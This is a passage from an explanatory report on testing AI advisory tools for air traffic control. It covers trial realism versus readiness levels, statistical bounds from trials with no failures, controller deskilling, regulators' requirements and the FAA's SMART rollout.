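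### Realistic trials of an early concept

TAPAS shows that a trial can be very realistic while the concept it tests is still immature. Its trials used operational staff and platforms close to the ones they work with. According to CORDIS, the project nevertheless started below TRL 1 and finished with TRL 1 complete and TRL 2 partly reached. Its prototypes were meant only for testing.

The low rating fits the controllers' mixed views on level 3. CORDIS describes level 3 as significantly different from current operations, so the team was still working out what the job should be.

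According to the same summary, integrating the tools with existing systems proved that adopting the AI in air traffic management is technically feasible. This is true in a narrow sense, because the tools received data in real formats and produced solutions that operators could use. But a provider that took "feasibility" to mean the project had completed V2 would rate it one stage too high.

A concept's readiness is separate from the fidelity of the trial that tests it. In a "Wizard of Oz" trial, a provider could put licensed controllers in a perfect replica of their control room and have a hidden colleague play the AI. The trial would be very realistic, but there would be no AI to put into service. Conversely, a tool that controllers have used safely for ten years remains at TRL 9 even if somebody tests a new alert colour for it with students on a laptop.

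Realism can still be worth the extra effort early on. Controllers in TAPAS pointed out that an aircraft turned off its route has to return to it at some point. Students using a simplified screen might well have missed this.

The readiness scale was made for equipment, so an algorithm can score highly before anyone knows whether people can work with it. The American Human Factors and Ergonomics Society tried to fill that gap in 2021 with a standard that defines nine human readiness levels. A simpler precaution is to rate each part of the concept separately and use the lowest rating for the whole. If conflict detection is at level 9, the AI's turns and the explanations are each at 4, and the procedure for an AI failure is at 2, the concept is at 2. The average would be almost 5, which would hide that nobody has worked out what to do when the AI fails.

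### What a trial can reveal

A small trial is good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a display confuses 30 per cent of controllers, the chance that it confuses at least one of 18 is 1 − 0.7¹⁸, or more than 99 per cent. The chance is about 95 per cent for a problem that affects 15 per cent of controllers, and about 17 per cent for one that affects 1 per cent.

The invented trial should therefore expose labels that people misread, information they keep looking for elsewhere, severe overload, and a division of tasks that breaks down in ordinary heavy traffic. Any one of these problems is a good reason to go back to the design, while finding none is a reason to proceed to a harder test.

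The trial is much weaker evidence about traffic it did not include. Its six main runs use only two scenarios, each in three disguised versions, so they test two traffic problems rather than six. An AI that handled both well could still fail when thunderstorms close half the sector, or when radar fails during a military exercise. To address this weakness, the trial would need more kinds of traffic rather than more controllers.

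### Bounds from a trial without failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right, known as the rule of three, works well when n is more than about 20. For events counted over time, the same reasoning gives a highest plausible rate of about 3 divided by the number of hours without an event.

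| Clean result | Highest rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| All 18 controllers reject the wrong turn | About 15% accept it |
| No loss of separation in all 108 main runs | About 2.8% of runs |
| No loss in the 72 main runs that had an AI | About 4% of runs |
| No loss in the 30 hours those 72 runs lasted | One per 10 hours |
| No loss in 300,000 hours | One per 100,000 hours |

The 2.8 per cent covers all 108 runs in the simulator session, including 36 with today's tools. The figure for the AI is the 4 per cent in the next row.

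Showing that losses happen less than once in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a loss. That is 34 years of one sector running day and night, or 720,000 simulator runs of 25 minutes. A single loss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. No trial with operators can come close to this, so a safety argument that relies on a trial without losses to show that accidents are rare is wrong.

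The bounds for runs are also too low, because runs by the same controller are not independent. In the worst case, a few controllers would lose separation in nearly every run and the others never would. The 108 runs would then provide little more information than one run from each of the 18 controllers, and the bound would go back up to about 15 per cent.

A better approach is to measure the probability of each step towards an accident separately and multiply the results. Suppose tests on recorded traffic show that one advisory in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. If controllers accept at most 15 per cent of those, at most 1.5 advisories in 10,000 lead to a bad turn. At that upper rate, a centre that receives 500 advisories a day would still have a bad turn about every 13 days. Other safeguards can prevent a bad turn from ending in a collision, such as the planning controller, the ground system's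 conflict alert and the collision-avoidance equipment on board. The safety case has to include an estimate of how often each one works.

This multiplication is valid only if controllers catch the AI's real errors as often as the planted one, and they may not. The AI is likely to make more of its errors in complicated traffic, when controllers have the least time to check, so the provider should measure both rates in the same kind of traffic.

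Fast simulation can provide the test hours needed for the AI, but not for the people using it. At 50 times real speed, 300,000 hours take 250 days on one machine or 25 days on ten. The software needs a rule for how the controller responds to each advisory, and the result depends on that rule.

### Effects that take months or years

TAPAS's controllers feared that years of monitoring would erode their skills, and some evidence from medicine suggests that the erosion can begin sooner. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes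 in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It compared three-month periods, and a one-day trial would have missed the effect.

Trust also changes with use. After a year of sound advice, controllers may have stopped checking it, which would make the tool more dangerous than it was in the trial. They may instead have learned which conflicts the AI handles badly, which would make it safer. The provider cannot predict from the trial which will happen.

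The policy of IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, on the loss of skill is that a controller who is responsible for decisions should always be able to manage the traffic safely when tools fail. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024), a conference paper, proposes training in automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year, but doesn't show that a year is the right interval. A provider could test this by bringing controllers back to the simulator after three, six and twelve months to work without the AI.

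The policy creates a problem if the AI is meant to help handle more traffic. In the best case that DLR reported, a sector with a digital controller took 25 per cent more traffic than its present maximum. If the digital controller stopped, the human controllers would have to handle a quarter more aircraft than that maximum. Regular training maintains a controller's skill but does not raise the number of aircraft one person can handle. IFATCA therefore opposes any increase in total workload without proof that people and automation together can operate safely at that level, and its policy mentions abnormal situations as well as normal ones. A trial can test part of this directly by switching the AI off at the higher traffic level and counting how many aircraft are still in the sector when control becomes unsafe.

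### What authorities ask for

A research project can choose its own standard of evidence, but a provider must satisfy an authority before putting a tool into service. Authorities in aviation, nuclear power and medicine use simulated work for different purposes.

| | EASA (European aviation) | NRC (US nuclear plants) | FDA (US medical devices) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main text | AI concept paper (2024) and rule proposal (2025) | NUREG-0711, third revision (2012) | Human factors guidance (2016) |
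| Timing of operator tests | During development, as part of a wider body of evidence | Once the design is essentially complete | On the final design |
| Participants | No fixed number | Licensed crews, no fixed number | At least 15 from each user group |
| Basis for passing | An argument that covers data, algorithm, human factors and safety | Criteria set beforehand for every scenario | No unacceptable risk from use errors; no fixed success rate |
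| After approval | Recorded data for continuous safety assessment | Monitoring of human performance | Reports of incidents and malfunctions |

EASA's 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance. Its scale defines level 1 as assistance to a person and level 2 as teamwork between a person and an AI. These levels are easy to confuse with the automation levels in the ATM master plan. The invented conflict tool, which proposes turns and waits, would be level 2 on the master plan's scale but probably level 1 on EASA's.

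Under the guidance, a developer defines the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work, shows that the training data cover them, and decides for each output whether the user needs an explanation. An operator trial can support the decision about explanations but provides little evidence for the other two tasks. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning, which both TAPAS tools use.

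In November 2025, EASA followed up with its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general draft specifications for trustworthy AI and ways to comply with them, in line with the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to separate fields of aviation. A provider should therefore check which text is in force before designing a trial. Regardless of the proposal, European rules already require air traffic providers to assess the safety of a change to their systems before putting it into service.

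The NRC's approach comes closest to the invented trial. During integrated system validation, complete crews work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents in a simulator that closely reproduces the final control room. The applicant has to resolve serious problems, and retest where necessary, before the plant operates. The last element of NUREG-0711 is a programme to monitor human performance after the plant starts running, because later changes to equipment, procedures or training can make the validation results out of date.

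The FDA focuses on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Representative users receive training similar to what real users would get, then wait long enough to forget some of it before performing these tasks with the final product under realistic conditions. The testers record mistakes and near misses and ask each participant what went wrong. One serious mistake among 15 participants can force a redesign if the product caused it.

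The number 15 comes from research on finding usability problems. Faulkner (2003) drew random groups from 60 people who had tried a timesheet program, and groups of 15 always found at least 90 per cent of the known problems. This supports using 15 people to find faults in a design, but not to estimate how often a rare error occurs. If none of the 15 makes the error, an error rate of up to 18 per cent is still plausible.

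Some medical decision support never reaches this test. Under US law, certain software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Transparency can therefore determine whether the FDA's device rules apply. A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still not do so, so the legal category is not reliable evidence of how doctors behave.

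### The FAA's planning tool

SMART, the American tool for planning air traffic hours or days ahead, is a recent example of an AI that went into service with little published evidence from operator trials. In May 2026, Bryan Bedford, head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that three competing vendors had each built a digital twin of American airspace, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). A digital twin would be a good place to try the tool with traffic managers, but a vendor could also use one to test only the algorithm. The FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists expected benefits such as lower fuel use but contains no test results.

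The FAA did announce a plan to test the tool in use. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* that a first demonstration would cover en-route airspace from 24,000 feet up. The FAA would then expand as it validated the process, Broderick reported in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. Shortly before the launch, Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Bedford had promised a 90-day testing period before any wider rollout. Airlines still did not know whether controllers would use the AI.

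Starting in live operations is more defensible for SMART than it would be for a tool that changes aircraft headings. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the national command centre. The centre passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. A bad recommendation therefore goes through several people, usually over some hours, before it has any effect.

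However, having several reviewers is a safeguard only if they notice mistakes, and each may assume that another has checked. A trial could have tested this in advance by giving the real chain of specialists and managers a few dozen recommendations, some of them based on old weather data.

The FAA began limited use of the tool around Washington on 21 September. On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked it to pause that use. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that the members had seen no safety evaluations or test reports. They asked whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk document and formally decided to put the tool into service, and how it had checked performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that their facility's managers had accepted.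 The FAA told a newspaper that it was still testing the tool, training employees and assessing the programme.

On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that SMART would go to all 22 en-route centres. The promised 90 days would have run until 20 December. The FAA had already extended the tool to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami after the launch, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). Ryan notes that the FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in its announcement.

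As evidence, the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures may be accurate, but they cover only the flights that somebody chose to reroute. To judge the tool, a reader would also need to know how many recommendations it made, how many were rejected and why, what happened to the other flights in the same airspace, how the tool affected workload, and what errors the specialists caught or missed.

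The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The union's president had spoken in April of the need for a system to manage the airspace before the day begins, so the union seems to object to the process more than the idea.

Outsiders cannot assign SMART a readiness level from its rollout date. TRL 9 requires that a system has been proven in service, and the date shows only when the tool entered service. None of this shows that SMART is unsafe or that the FAA tested it badly, and the agency may hold trial reports it has not released.

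### Evidence to collect after the simulator

For the invented conflict tool, the provider can move from the simulator to everyday use in steps that each put slightly more at risk.

| Step | What it adds | Reason to stop or go back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast simulation on fresh traffic, without operators | The AI's error rate in storms, with missing data and in rare conflicts; an exam such as Machine Basic Training adds expert judgement | Dangerous advice in any condition the tool is supposed to handle |
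| A second trial with the near-final system | Full teams, radio, shifts of normal length, and AI failures at the highest planned traffic level | Controllers cannot take over safely |
| The tool running unseen beside live operations | Real weather, pilots and data faults | Unsafe or outdated advisories, or too many false alerts |
| Advisories shown to a spare controller beside the working one | Whether advice arrives in time to be useful | The spare controller would often act before the AI does |
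| Supervised use in one sector in light traffic | Real responsibility and real consequences | Any accepted wrong advisory that nobody on duty caught |
| Gradual extension to more sectors and heavier traffic | More hours and more kinds of traffic | Results worse than in sectors without the tool |
| Permanent monitoring | Changes in skill and reliance | Controllers catch fewer planted errors, or do worse without the AI, than they did at the start |

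Running the tool in shadow mode, where operators don't see its advice, takes little effort for the amount of evidence it gives. A tool that produces 200 advisories a day will produce 18,000 in 90 days. Instructors cannot review all of them, but they could judge a random sample of 600. If they found no unsafe advice, the true rate would probably be below 0.5 per cent. They should look separately at advisories issued in storms or with missing data, because a random sample will contain few of those. The team can run the traffic forward in the simulator to see where a proposed turn would have led.

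If the quietest sectors receive the AI tool first, the provider will be comparing quiet sectors that have it with busy ones that don't. If all sectors start in the same week, a change in the weather or the season will look like an effect of the AI. Drawing lots for the starting dates, within groups of similar sectors, solves both problems, and the only drawback is that some managers have to wait. The FAA gave up most of this opportunity when it moved to all 22 centres at once, because it will soon have no centre without SMART to compare the others with.

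Before each step begins, the provider should write down the reasons for stopping it and name the person who can order the stop. A date alone is a poor criterion, because ninety days in which the AI issued advice on only twelve conflicts would provide less evidence than two busy weeks.

Some of the evidence is also no longer valid when the software changes. If the developer retrains the AI, the provider has to repeat the fast simulation and the unseen running, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. The provider can keep the operator trial results as long as the display is the same and the new advice is similar in timing and style. If the new version proposes turns two minutes later, for example, the controllers' task changes and the provider has to repeat the operator trials.
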